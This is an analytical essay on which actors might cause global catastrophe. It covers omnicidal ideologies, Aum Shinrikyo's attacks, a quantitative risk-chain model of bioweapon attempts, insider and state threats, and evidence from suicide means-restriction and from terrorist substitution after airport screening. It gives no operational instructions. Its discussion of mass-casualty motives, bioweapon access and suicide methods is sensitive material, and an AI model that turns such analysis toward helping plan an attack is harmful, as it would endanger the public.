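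In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that they knew of no non-state group or individual who had openly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform. In May 2025, a follower of efilism bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring several others. Efilism is an extreme form of the belief that nobody should have children, and it holds that life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing. A lone car bomber is far less dangerous than a group with a pathogen, but the idea now has followers outside academic philosophy.

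### Different aims need different weapons

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts dangerous agents by aim as well as motive, because two people with the same motive can want different things. The four aims are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilization, to start an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. Many agents have only one of these as their ultimate goal, though someone could pursue several at once.

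The aim affects the choice of weapon, because most agents want something to remain afterwards:

| Aim | Example | What the agent wants to survive | What the agent would avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a large part of humanity | Pentti Linkola | Nature and a much smaller human population | Anything that kills everyone or ruins the environment |
| Destroying civilization | Ted Kaczynski | People who can live without industry | Anything that kills everyone |
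| Starting an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo | The chosen believers | Anything that kills the believers too |
| Human extinction | Gaia Liberation Front | Other species | Nuclear war, or anything else that devastates nature |

RISE, the group that planned to repopulate the Earth with its own members, also needed a method that would spare them. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that police and intelligence agencies could use such requirements to work out which methods a group is likely to seek.

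An environmentalist and a negative utilitarian may both want humanity gone but disagree about the means. A weapon that affected only human beings would suit the environmentalist, who wants animals to flourish. It would not satisfy a negative utilitarian who counts the suffering of animals, because the surviving animals would still suffer.

These limits offer no protection if the attacker misjudges the weapon, or if a cult preparing for a chosen day accidentally releases something before then.

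### Why groups are harder to find than individuals

Kallenborn and Ackerman worry less about the few individuals who want to kill everyone, because every route to extinction they consider is much harder for one person than for a group. People sometimes join terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement, but few would agree to end the world for those reasons. That leaves ideology as a motive, and an ideology that requires its followers to help kill everyone they know will attract very few people.

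Recruiting is also risky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone needs four partners and approaches people one at a time, and that one in ten of those who refuse goes to the police. If half of the people approached would agree, the recruiter has about a 68 per cent chance of finding all four before anybody reports the plan. If only one in a hundred would agree, the chance falls to about one in 14,000. A sect therefore matters much more than a scattered handful of fanatics, because it has already brought together people who are likely to agree.

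The filter can fail. A leader can hide the real purpose from most of the people who do the work, since a technician who believes a laboratory is making medicine need not share the group's ideology. Cults can also pressure members into doing things they would never have chosen. The filter works only while an attack needs several people, so any tool that could replace skilled accomplices would weaken it.

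It is also much weaker against harms short of extinction. Few ideologies call for extinction, but many have justified killing thousands of people, and their followers have easily found partners.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or the collapse of civilization is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They judged how much motivation, skill and luck each route to catastrophe would take, and they call their ratings preliminary. Their conclusion depends on capability as much as on motive. They say the few groups that wanted such a catastrophe were far from able to cause one, and they expect advances in technology, including AI, to lower the barriers. Their estimate therefore supports the view that willing groups are rare, but we can't infer from it that the risk would stay low if access became easy.

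### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the hardest case for the view that extremists always want the world to survive. Asahara Shoko founded the group in the 1980s and drew its teachings from Buddhism, Hinduism and Christianity. He took the idea of Armageddon from Christianity, expected it to be a third world war, and believed he would emerge from it as a new Christ.

In 1990 Asahara and other members stood for the Diet, Japan's parliament, and lost badly. The loss may have ended his hope of gaining power legally. Kallenborn and Ackerman date the cult's turn to violence from this defeat, but in November 1989 members had already murdered a lawyer who was working against the cult, along with his wife and baby son.

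Over the next few years Aum looked for weapons of almost every kind. It tried to produce biological weapons and released them several times without killing anyone, as far as investigators know. It also took an interest in uranium in Australia and looked for a machine that could cause earthquakes. It had more success with nerve gas, which members released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. Their targets included judges hearing a case against the cult.

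By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid Aum's buildings, and the cult's leaders had found out. On 20 March, two days before the raids, members released sarin on trains running through Tokyo's government district. Japanese courts later found that the leaders had hoped to disrupt the police investigation. The cult attacked when it did because it was about to lose its weapons and its freedom, which explains the date without any appeal to prophecy.

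Scholars disagree about what Aum ultimately wanted. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, argues in *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) that Asahara went from predicting the end of the world to trying to bring it about, believing that destruction would purify what remained. Torres places Aum among movements that advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's shorter version of Kallenborn and Ackerman's article, describes a plan to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Asahara may have hoped for such a war earlier, but that cannot explain the subway attack, which came more than three years after the Soviet Union broke up.

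The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer also interviewed members after the attack, some of them in prison, and gave a different account of their beliefs. They expected other powers to start a nuclear war and believed that Aum would protect its followers, who would then rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. The apocalypse gave meaning to their lives in the cult, but they did not describe human extinction as a goal. In a passage that Torres quotes, Juergensmeyer reports that people "with great karma" and those under Aum's protection were supposed to survive.

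Neither set of interviews can settle what Asahara intended. Ordinary members knew little about the weapons programme, and people facing trial or public disgrace had good reason to play down the cult's violence. Former members who had turned against Asahara may have had reasons to exaggerate it. Asahara never clearly explained his intentions before Japan executed him in 2018.

The two readings overlap. Even if Aum meant to start the apocalypse, it expected to survive, so it was not omnicidal in the strict sense. Its leaders had also shown that they would kill strangers with nerve gas to protect the group, which is true even if Juergensmeyer is right about what the members believed. Aum would probably have refused a button that killed everyone, but it is much less certain that Asahara would have refused one that killed everyone outside the group.

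### The label "apocalyptic"

Aum and the attacks of 2001 persuaded many scholars that terrorism was becoming apocalyptic. In 2020, Justin Meggitt, who studies religion at Cambridge, warned against the label. His paper *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"* found that writers used the word to mean at least three things. Some meant only that an attack was catastrophic, some also meant that the attackers wanted to bring about a new world, and others meant a link with ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. Readers may therefore take "apocalyptic terrorist" to mean someone who wants to end the world when the writer means something much milder.

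Apocalyptic belief is also a very poor predictor of violence. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end of the world for generations without trying to cause it, and Meggitt suggests that such beliefs may even keep some people from turning to terrorism. Among groups that do become violent, he points out, the worst violence often comes when apocalyptic belief is fading and members are starting to leave, so anyone watching only for rising fervour would often miss it.

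Meggitt's example of careless reading concerns the manifesto of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. One scholar treated a verse it quotes from Revelation as evidence that the biblical book still inspires hatred of Muslims. But the manifesto quotes Revelation only once, as often as it quotes Tennyson, in 1,518 pages.

Meggitt calls the tendency to see a threat to human existence too readily "pale horse syndrome", after the horse that Death rides in Revelation. The mistake can have consequences outside universities. In August 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then the highest-ranking American military officer, said that Islamic State had an "apocalyptic, end-of-days strategic vision" and would eventually have to be defeated. Humanities Futures' *Apocalyptic Politics* observes that the group's apocalyptic character had become part of the American case for military action.

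Meggitt proposed a moratorium on the word, though he doubted that anyone would observe it. His longer article, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020), recommends only a narrower definition and much more caution. Heather Gregg had complained in *Defining and Distinguishing Secular and Religious Terrorism* (2014) that apocalyptic groups received disproportionate attention, which made religious terrorism in general look irrational and left governments with few ideas about how to respond to it.

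These criticisms support the view that willingness decides, because they rule out many of the people who were thought might end the world. But the label could still fit some of those who remain, and Aum's leaders did try to obtain weapons that could kill on an enormous scale.

### Catastrophe without a wish for extinction

The main reply to this view is that a group could cause a catastrophe without wanting extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two ways this could happen even if the attack itself were fairly small.

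One is to sabotage a defence. If an asteroid were approaching and a single mission could deflect it, a group that delayed the mission could doom everyone without directly hurting anyone. Saboteurs might not even intend a catastrophe. Radical environmentalists might attack a project to cool the climate because they objected to tampering with nature, and ethnic nationalists might wreck peace talks between two nuclear powers because they disliked the terms.

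The other is to provoke a damaging reaction. Suppose terrorists killed many people with an engineered pathogen, and governments responded by shutting down much of the research in that field. Scientists might then lack the tools to deal with a worse natural pandemic. A large attack could also absorb a government's money and attention for years while other dangers grew.

Both routes require much less skill than building a weapon that could kill everyone, and ordinary political motives would be enough. But the asteroid or the natural pandemic would have to arrive at the wrong time, so Kallenborn and Ackerman rate these routes as unlikely too. The attackers' wish for a surviving world offers no protection in these cases.

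A more direct problem for the willingness view is that the need for survivors rules out only weapons that would kill the attacker's own people. Believers who expect God to protect them may think no weapon would kill them. Others might hope to protect themselves with a shelter or a vaccine. White supremacists who dream of a race war, a cult that expects to rule the ruins and a group like RISE would all refuse the button in Torres's thought experiment, but any of them might press one they believed would spare them.

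## The view that powerful institutions, not outside extremists, hold the real buttons

Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and the other groups that wanted a catastrophe never came close to owning a weapon that could kill millions. Nine governments own such weapons today, and governments, companies and universities employ most of the people who could develop new ones. The institutional view holds that any assessment of who might destroy the world should begin with those who already have the means.

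The case is clearest for nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of the world's stock, and an American president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. Governments also have by far the longest record with biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes state programmes that used the newest science to design agents not found in nature, as well as Japan's use of plague to cause an epidemic in China in the Second World War. The paper finds no evidence that any state tried to develop a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. But a government might want one as a deterrent if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down.

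Small groups have had much less success. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* attributes Aum's failures with biological weapons as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better.

A few powerful holders can also create as much risk as many weaker ones. The 10,000 holders in Sotos's example created a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. Two heads of state would create the same risk if each had a one in 2,000 chance per year of starting a civilization-ending war. That would be a very high rate for deliberate mass murder, but a leader may also launch in a crisis or because of a false alarm.

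### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple model to find out whether biohackers, disgruntled postdocs or bad governments are the most likely source of a biological catastrophe. The model treats an attack as a chain of steps from an actor's intention to a biological event. The actor must have an idea, put it into practice, test it, avoid capture and cause harm on a large scale. Failure at any step ends the attempt.

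The model has two main assumptions. The first is that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with its resources, which Sandberg and Nelson call power, along an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply over some middle range and levels off near certainty for the strongest. The second assumption is that power follows a power law, meaning that weak actors are very common and actors become much rarer as power increases. The steps are independent, so an actor's chance of completing the chain is the product of its chances at every step.

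An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions combine. Suppose 100,000 weak actors and ten strong ones each attempt a six-step attack. A weak actor has a 10 per cent chance of passing each step, so its chance of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and 100,000 attempts produce 0.1 successes on average. A strong actor has an 80 per cent chance at each step, so its chance of passing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, and ten attempts produce about 2.6 successes on average. A successful attack is therefore about 26 times as likely to come from a strong actor, even though weak actors outnumber strong ones by 10,000 to one.

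Fewer steps reverse the result:

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 100,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 5.1 |

Removing a step makes a weak actor ten times as likely to succeed, but it helps a strong actor very little, because the strong actor would probably have passed that step anyway. If s and w are the strong and weak actors' chances at each step, strong actors produce more successes when:

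(s / w)^N > number of weak actors / number of strong actors

Here s/w is 8 and the right-hand side is 10,000, so strong actors lead over weak ones only when the chain has five or more steps.

Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general conclusion. If a biological event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become the likelier perpetrators as the number of steps falls. The most powerful actor need not be the likeliest perpetrator, however, because such actors are rarer, and more resources add hardly anything to the chance of success once an actor is almost certain to pass every step.

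### When every step becomes easier

Technology can also make steps easier without removing them. In the six-step example, doubling weak actors' chance at one step doubles their expected number of successes, from 0.1 to 0.2. Doubling their chance at all six steps multiplies the expected number by 2⁶, or 64, to 6.4. If the same technology raised strong actors' chance at each step from 80 to 90 per cent, the ten strong actors would be expected to produce only 5.3 successes, so weak actors would become the more likely source of a success.

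Raising a weak actor's chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent at every step multiplies successes by weak actors by about 11, slightly more than making one step certain would. A general-purpose tool that helped a little with every step could therefore matter more than a breakthrough in one technique.

The opposite happens when one step stays very hard. Suppose that weak actors have a 90 per cent chance of completing each of five steps but only a one in a million chance of completing the sixth. The 100,000 actors would then produce about 0.06 successes, fewer than at the start, even though five of the six steps had become almost trivial. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits what an actor can achieve.

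Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that nobody can tell from a new organism's design alone whether it would cause a global catastrophe, because its spread depends mostly on the world around it. Finding out would take a large and expensive programme, which Montague thinks only a well-resourced actor that set out to do harm could manage. That would rule out lone attackers and well-meaning scientists who made a mistake.

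Montague puts the difficulty at tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times that of earlier steps, but gives no measurement to support this, and the paper starts from the absence of empirical data. The argument is persuasive about why designing a global catastrophe should be hard, but much less reassuring about attacks that would kill thousands. Montague also says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that weak actors make up most of the danger, but in their model this is true only when the chain is short.

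### How far the model supports the institutional view

The model compares the possible culprits for an event that has happened. It does not show that such an event is likely. It also assumes that the actors already intend to cause one, so all ten strong actors try in the six-step example. If each had a 3 per cent chance of trying, their expected number of successes would be about 0.08, below the weak actors' 0.1. Governments have many reasons not to start a pandemic that would reach their own citizens, so the model cannot settle the argument about willingness.

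Resources also do not guarantee competence. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, as well as Aum's, achieved little of military value for the money and people they used. Secrecy contributed by forcing senior officials to trust subordinates' reports about work that few others could check. If a strong actor's chance at each step were 40 per cent instead of 80, ten strong actors would produce only 0.04 expected successes in the six-step example, and weak actors would again be the more likely source.

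The institutional view is stronger where a government already has a working weapon. The government completed the difficult steps years ago, so using the weapon now mostly requires a decision.

### Kemp's argument: catastrophe as a by-product

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, extended the case beyond weapons in a 2021 BBC essay, *Agents of Doom*. He argued that a small number of powerful institutions produce most catastrophic risk, among them the military-industrial complexes of a few countries, the fossil-fuel industry and the largest technology companies. Nobody else has the resources, since one person cannot build a nuclear arsenal and one household's emissions make no measurable difference to the climate.

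The people who run these institutions almost never want a disaster. They accept some risk of one because the activity makes them money or because they fear a rival will get ahead. A company keeps its profits while everybody bears the danger. Similarly, each government in an arms race may think it is making its own people safer, even as the two together make a war more destructive.

Nearly everyone Kemp has in mind would refuse to press a doomsday button. If he is right, judging people by whether they would press one misses those who are doing the most to endanger the world. Someone who would never choose to kill a billion people may still approve a policy that adds a one in 10,000 chance of killing that many, especially if the benefits are immediate and colleagues think the risk is smaller.

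Kemp's argument is strong on who controls the hazards but weaker as a measure of risk. Around 100 producers account for most industrial carbon emissions only if one counts the emissions from customers burning their fuel. Holding half of the world's warheads does not make a government responsible for half the chance of nuclear war, because that chance also depends on how it commands them and what crises it faces. Governments also do most of the work of preventing catastrophes, such as monitoring diseases and negotiating arms treaties, so weakening them could increase some of the dangers Kemp wants to reduce.

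### Malevolent people who reach power

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worried about leaders who want to hurt people. They used "malevolent" for people who score high on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They thought dictators such as Hitler and Stalin fit this description, and had caused some of the worst suffering in history because they controlled states.

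Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolence and power tend to go together. Malevolent people often want power more than others do, and their willingness to lie and to ruin rivals can help them get it, especially where courts and elections are weak. Once in office, they can remove the people who might object. Althaus and Baumann therefore wanted researchers to develop tests of malevolence that are hard to fake, and political systems that keep malevolent people out of high office.

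The historical evidence for this is suggestive but one-sided. Studying the worst dictators reveals cruelty and vanity, but it doesn't show how many leaders with similar traits did no exceptional harm. Psychologists can't examine dead leaders, so they have to rely on accounts by people who often had reasons to flatter or condemn those leaders. A test for malevolence would also be dangerous, because a government could use it as an excuse to ban its opponents.

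Even a malevolent leader usually needs a country to rule, just as most extremists need a surviving world. But this need can disappear. In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Hitler ordered the destruction of the country's remaining factories, bridges and railways, which would have left the survivors with almost nothing. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to obstruct the order, and many officials and commanders did not carry it out. A dictator who could do the same damage alone by pressing a button would not need their cooperation.

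### The insider

An extremist who could never build a weapon might get access by working for an institution that has one. In the most often cited American case, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to news organizations and two US senators in September and October 2001, killing five people and sickening 17 others. Life scientists in a Swiss project on misuse, described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, cited the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research in their field so far.

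The US Department of Justice closed its investigation in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years and was responsible for a flask of spores that investigators identified as the source of the material in the letters. They thought he might have wanted to save a troubled vaccine programme, and they pointed to his history of mental illness. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

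Other experts have questioned parts of the official account. A committee of the US National Research Council reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with a link to Ivins's flask, but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. In a 2014 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the material without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years investigating a different scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and paid several million dollars to settle his lawsuit. In 2011, however, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed Ivins's medical records and supported the finding that he was responsible. They thought his history should have kept him from working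 with anthrax.

The National Research Council's committee did confirm that the bacteria belonged to a strain that laboratories used for research. The attacker may therefore have been an insider even if Ivins was innocent, though an outsider could also have obtained the bacteria from a laboratory.

If the official account is right, the case shows that a trusted employee with a private motive can turn an institution's materials against the public, but not that extremists often get such jobs. Saving a vaccine programme is not an extremist cause, and it would make no sense as a reason to end the world. The attack also fell far short of mass casualties.

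Insiders blur the line between strong and weak actors on which the risk-chain model depends. An employee may have only an ordinary salary, but the job provides equipment, training and an innocent explanation for being in the laboratory at night. In the six-step example, 20 employees who could each do whatever a strong actor can do would produce 5.2 successes on average, twice as many as the ten strong actors. Real insiders would succeed less often because they have to hide what they are doing from colleagues who understand the work. Identifying such people in advance is a matter for access controls, but an institution with thousands of staff cannot assume that they all share its aims.

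### The captured state or programme

Extremists can also get access by taking over an institution, or part of one. Aum tried to do this legally in 1990, when its members ran for parliament. The Nazi party succeeded when Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, and his government went on to murder about six million Jews. It could do this without a doomsday button because it had police, railways, an army and many thousands of people who would follow orders. Capturing a state solves the recruiting problem that small groups face, because most of the people who do the work need not have joined for the cause.

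A state can also lose control of its weapons without extremists governing it. Myhrvold (2013) argued that small, bankrupt states with nuclear weapons had become a greater threat, because countries with the least to lose have the most potential to do something terrible. He added that each new nuclear state might pass on its knowledge. Libya's nuclear programme relied on technology and materials from Pakistan and North Korea, and the collapse of the Soviet Union helped spread nuclear knowledge and possibly complete weapons.

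The record since then is less alarming than this might suggest. Libya was a state, and the Soviet collapse put a vast arsenal at risk but is not known to have armed any non-state group. Still, the safety of that arsenal depended on guards and officials who kept doing their jobs while their country broke up, and the next collapse may not go as well.

Both routes weaken the contrast between institutions and extremists. An employee or new leader may be an extremist who does not share the institution's official aims, so anyone who counts only outsiders or looks only at those aims will underestimate how many extremists might gain access.

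### Whether the concentration will last

People who think access is the deciding factor can accept nearly all of this as a description of the present, but they reply that today's concentration of power reflects today's technology. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* makes the related argument that as the knowledge, talent and resources needed for an attack decline, attempts will come from people who would not have tried before. If so, the history of attacks by people who could manage one in the past would be a poor guide to future attacks.

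The risk-chain model supports this reply as much as it supports the institutional view, because its result reverses when the chain gets shorter. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a trend of "deskilling", in which biological work requires less education and experience than it used to. Their example is an annual competition in which school and university students engineer microorganisms. They write that the winning entries are as sophisticated as work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do several years earlier. But these students have teachers, equipment and a legitimate purpose, and their winning projects are far from being weapons.

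Defenders of the institutional view answer that new capabilities usually appear first inside institutions, which have the money and staff to develop them. If someone invents a cheap and terrible weapon, they will more probably be working for a government or a company than in a garage, so insiders and leaders would have access before any outsider. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* called it a "myth" that do-it-yourself biology could offer terrorists the knowledge and equipment they need. More recently, Cassidy Nelson, who helped to build the risk-chain model, and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have complained that AI companies concentrate too much on the lone terrorist with a virus. In a passage quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they warn that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously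 under-examined".

This answer is convincing about who will have a new weapon first, but the first years may not be the most dangerous. Suppose 100 people in one laboratory can make a weapon today and 100,000 will be able to make it in twenty years. If the chance that each person uses it stays the same, the yearly risk will be about a thousand times higher by then, as long as that risk is still small. The laboratory's head start helps only if someone uses those twenty years to develop a defence or stop the weapon from spreading.

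How long a head start lasts depends on the technology. For about eighty years, only states have had nuclear weapons. If Kallenborn and Ackerman are right about the student competition, some skills in biology have spread beyond advanced laboratories in less than a tenth of that time.

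## The view that access changes willingness, in either direction

A thousandfold rise in the number of holders raises the expected number of uses a thousandfold only if new holders are as likely to use the weapon as earlier ones. Sotos's survival model assumes they are. People who think access changes willingness reject that assumption, but they disagree about whether access makes people more or less willing to use the weapon.

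In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos himself says a constant chance is unlikely in any real civilization. His model also ignores the psychological effects of a near miss, though he says willingness might change on a planet whose inhabitants had watched a sister planet destroy itself.

### Letting the chance vary with access

A small change to the model adds the missing link. Let P, each holder's yearly chance of using the button, depend on E, the number of holders:

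P = P₀ × (E / E₀)^k

E₀ and P₀ are the starting values, and k is how strongly willingness responds to access. If k is zero, willingness stays the same as access spreads. If k is positive, the average holder becomes more willing, and if k is negative, less willing. The expected number of uses per year is E times P, which works out as:

E × P = E₀ × P₀ × (E / E₀)^(1 + k)

Take Sotos's case of 10,000 holders who each have a one in ten million chance of using the button in a year, and suppose that access spreads to a million people:

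| k | Each holder's yearly chance afterwards | Rise in the yearly rate of use | Median time to the first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1,000-fold | 8 months |
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 100-fold | 7 years |
| −0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 10-fold | 70 years |
| −1 | 1 in a billion | none | 700 years |

These values of k are only illustrative. Nobody has measured k for any weapon, and it may change as access spreads. Still, the same hundredfold rise in access could leave people with eight months or 70 years, depending on k, which most discussions of the subject implicitly set to zero. If k were below −1, wider access would make the world safer.

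k can be positive even if no individual becomes more willing to use the button, because newcomers may be more willing than the original holders. Amodei worries about this possibility. Suppose the original 10,000 holders don't change, but each of the 990,000 newcomers is ten times as likely as an original holder to use the button. The average chance then rises almost tenfold, close to the tenfold rise the formula gives for k = 0.5.

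If wider access is dangerous because it reaches people who are already willing to use the button, someone who could identify those people could try to keep it away from them. Screening people beforehand would be much less useful if having the button is what makes them willing to use it.

### How access could make people more willing

The most familiar reason access might increase willingness is that people rarely make plans for things they cannot do. This is also the reason behind Torres's worry about people who are harmless today. A person who hates humanity but has no means of harming it may never decide whether they would kill everyone. Once they can get a weapon, they have a reason to decide, and they can start planning to use it. In one sense such a person was willing all along, but nobody could have known, perhaps not even them.

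Ease also matters because a weapon that is quick to use can be used by people acting on a passing mood, as well as by those with settled convictions. Someone who would use a weapon only during a two-week crisis could complete an attack that took an afternoon, but not one that took a month of steady work.

People also have to think of a method before they can choose it. They can get the idea from news reports, official warnings or the first successful attack. They learn more from a first attack than from a warning, because the attack shows that the method works and how the world responds.

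Finally, the people who try hardest to get a weapon are likely to be the ones who want to use it. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who acquires the necessary skills in order to end civilization. That person's probability of using them is one, and a single such holder reduces the model's survival time to zero. This selection is probably strongest while access is difficult, because getting a weapon then takes years of deliberate effort. If a weapon became as common as a kitchen knife, most holders would never have sought it, and the average holder would be less willing to use it than the early seekers were. Selection can therefore make k negative even though it makes the first illicit holders very dangerous.

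### How access could make people less willing

A group that owns a mass-casualty weapon can make demands that nobody would otherwise take seriously. If it uses the weapon, it loses most of that bargaining power and gives every government a reason to destroy it. The group may therefore do better by keeping the weapon and threatening to use it. This argument doesn't apply to omnicidal agents, because they have no demands to make.

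Supporters may object too. Jenkins, for example, described jihadists' disputes over Muslim deaths. A group can put off that argument while it has no weapon, but once it has one, it must settle the argument and may split or lose donors as a result.

The thought of using a weapon may also feel different to someone who has one. A person can enjoy a fantasy of revenge for years and recoil when acting on it would mean killing particular people. This seems psychologically plausible, but Aum Shinrikyo is a poor example of it, because its members killed people with nerve gas in Matsumoto and then used it again in Tokyo.

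The United States used two nuclear weapons in August 1945, when no other country had any. More governments have them now, and none has used one in war since. The rate of use has therefore fallen as the number of holders has grown, as it would if k were well below −1. But the first use came at the end of a world war, and every later holder has known that other countries might strike back and has been able to see photographs of Hiroshima. Nobody can separate the effect of possession from the effects of possible retaliation and the memory of Hiroshima. Governments also have a country to lose, so their behavior is a doubtful guide to how a lone extremist would behave.

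### When British gas became safer

The best-measured evidence that access affects a deadly act comes from research on suicide. Until the 1960s, British homes used gas made from coal, which contained a lot of poisonous carbon monoxide. In 1963, domestic gas accounted for about 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then switched to gas with less and less carbon monoxide, for reasons unrelated to suicide.

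Kreitman (1976) analysed suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 in England and Wales and in Scotland in *The coal gas story*. Suicides by gas fell markedly among men and women of every age group, and the timing matched the fall in the gas's carbon monoxide content. Kreitman checked whether changes in how officials classified deaths could explain the pattern, and looked at accident figures and the kinds of people who had used gas. He thought a simple causal explanation was likely and doubted that better psychiatric care or voluntary agencies could have had such an effect.

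Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, collected figures showing that suicides by gas in England and Wales fell by 85 per cent between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and all suicides by 33 per cent. Some people turned to other methods. Kreitman found that suicides without gas generally increased, in some groups by a great deal.

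National totals give a rough idea of how much substitution there was. England and Wales had 5,714 suicides in 1963, of which about 2,290 involved gas, and 3,693 in 1975, when almost none did. The annual number of suicides by other methods therefore rose by about 260, while gas suicides fell by about 2,290. Even if all of that rise was substitution, suicides by other methods replaced only about one in nine of the gas suicides. The true share could be higher if suicides by other methods would otherwise have fallen, but suicides were increasing in most other European countries at the time.

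Other countries had different results. According to Lim and colleagues, total suicides rose by 31 per cent in the Netherlands, 12 per cent in West Germany and 34 per cent in Belgium as gas became safer. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by about 14 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even complete substitution could account for fewer than half of those extra deaths, so something else must have been driving suicides up. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that the rise in other suicides in Scotland and the Netherlands coincided with the change in gas but was not caused by it. Gas had also accounted for a much smaller share of suicides in the Netherlands, West Germany and Belgium than in England, so removing that method could prevent fewer deaths.

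Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries in which governments or suppliers had restricted a poison. Suicides by the restricted poison usually fell, without an equal shift to other methods. None of the studies was a randomized experiment, and nearly all compared a country before and after the restriction, so other changes in the same years could have affected the results.

In *Suicide epidemics*, Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011) studied the opposite case, where a new method becomes available. They examined three periods in which a new source of gas became a common means of suicide. The first was the spread of domestic gas suicides in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935. Among men, gas suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000 people, while suicides by all other methods fell by only 0.9. The new method mostly added deaths rather than replacing other methods, and total suicides rose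 by 29 per cent among men and 61 per cent among women.

The evidence from the two later periods is less clear. In Taiwan, total suicides among men rose by 71 per cent between 1999 and 2006 as a new method spread. But they had been rising since the early 1990s, and Thomas and colleagues found no sign that the rise had accelerated. In England and Wales between 1975 and 1992, total suicides rose among men and fell by almost half among women, few of whom used the new method.

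### What the gas story says about willingness

A fall in deaths shows that access matters, but not that it changes what people want to do. Fewer people may have tried to kill themselves, or just as many may have tried with something less deadly and survived. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* recounts that suicides in Western Samoa rose after a very toxic pesticide arrived and fell after the authorities banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow the same path. Access seems to have affected how many attempts were fatal much more than how many people made one.

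Judging by the British figures, the wish to die must have passed for many people. If it had been constant, people who survived an attempt or gave up the idea of gas would have gone on to use something else, and the total number of suicides would have returned to its earlier level within a few years. It was still down in 1975. Lim and colleagues likewise say that restricting poisons helps partly because many attempts are impulsive.

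The gas story has limited bearing on mass murder. Most suicidal people are no danger to anyone else, and someone who wants to die may have little in common with someone who wants millions of strangers to die. The timing also differs, which matters just as much. A person in despair in 1960 had a lethal poison in the kitchen, but a person who wanted to start a pandemic would need months or years, and a passing crisis would be over by then. The difficulty of getting such a weapon already protects the world from people who act on impulse. The gas story is therefore most relevant to weapons as quick to use as Bostrom's "very easy nukes", and to people who already have the means at hand, such as a laboratory worker going through a bad month.

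### Hijackers and metal detectors

Terrorists are a closer comparison, because they plan. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied how terrorists responded. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that they expected terrorist groups to behave rather like firms. If one type of attack became harder to carry out, a group with limited resources would switch to a similar type.

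Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of each type of attack from the earlier numbers of every type, then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. This method can show whether one type of attack rises as another falls. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

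Sandler thought the shift could make matters worse. According to the US National Science Foundation, he concluded that when governments protected buildings, terrorists attacked people instead. There may have been fewer incidents but more casualties.

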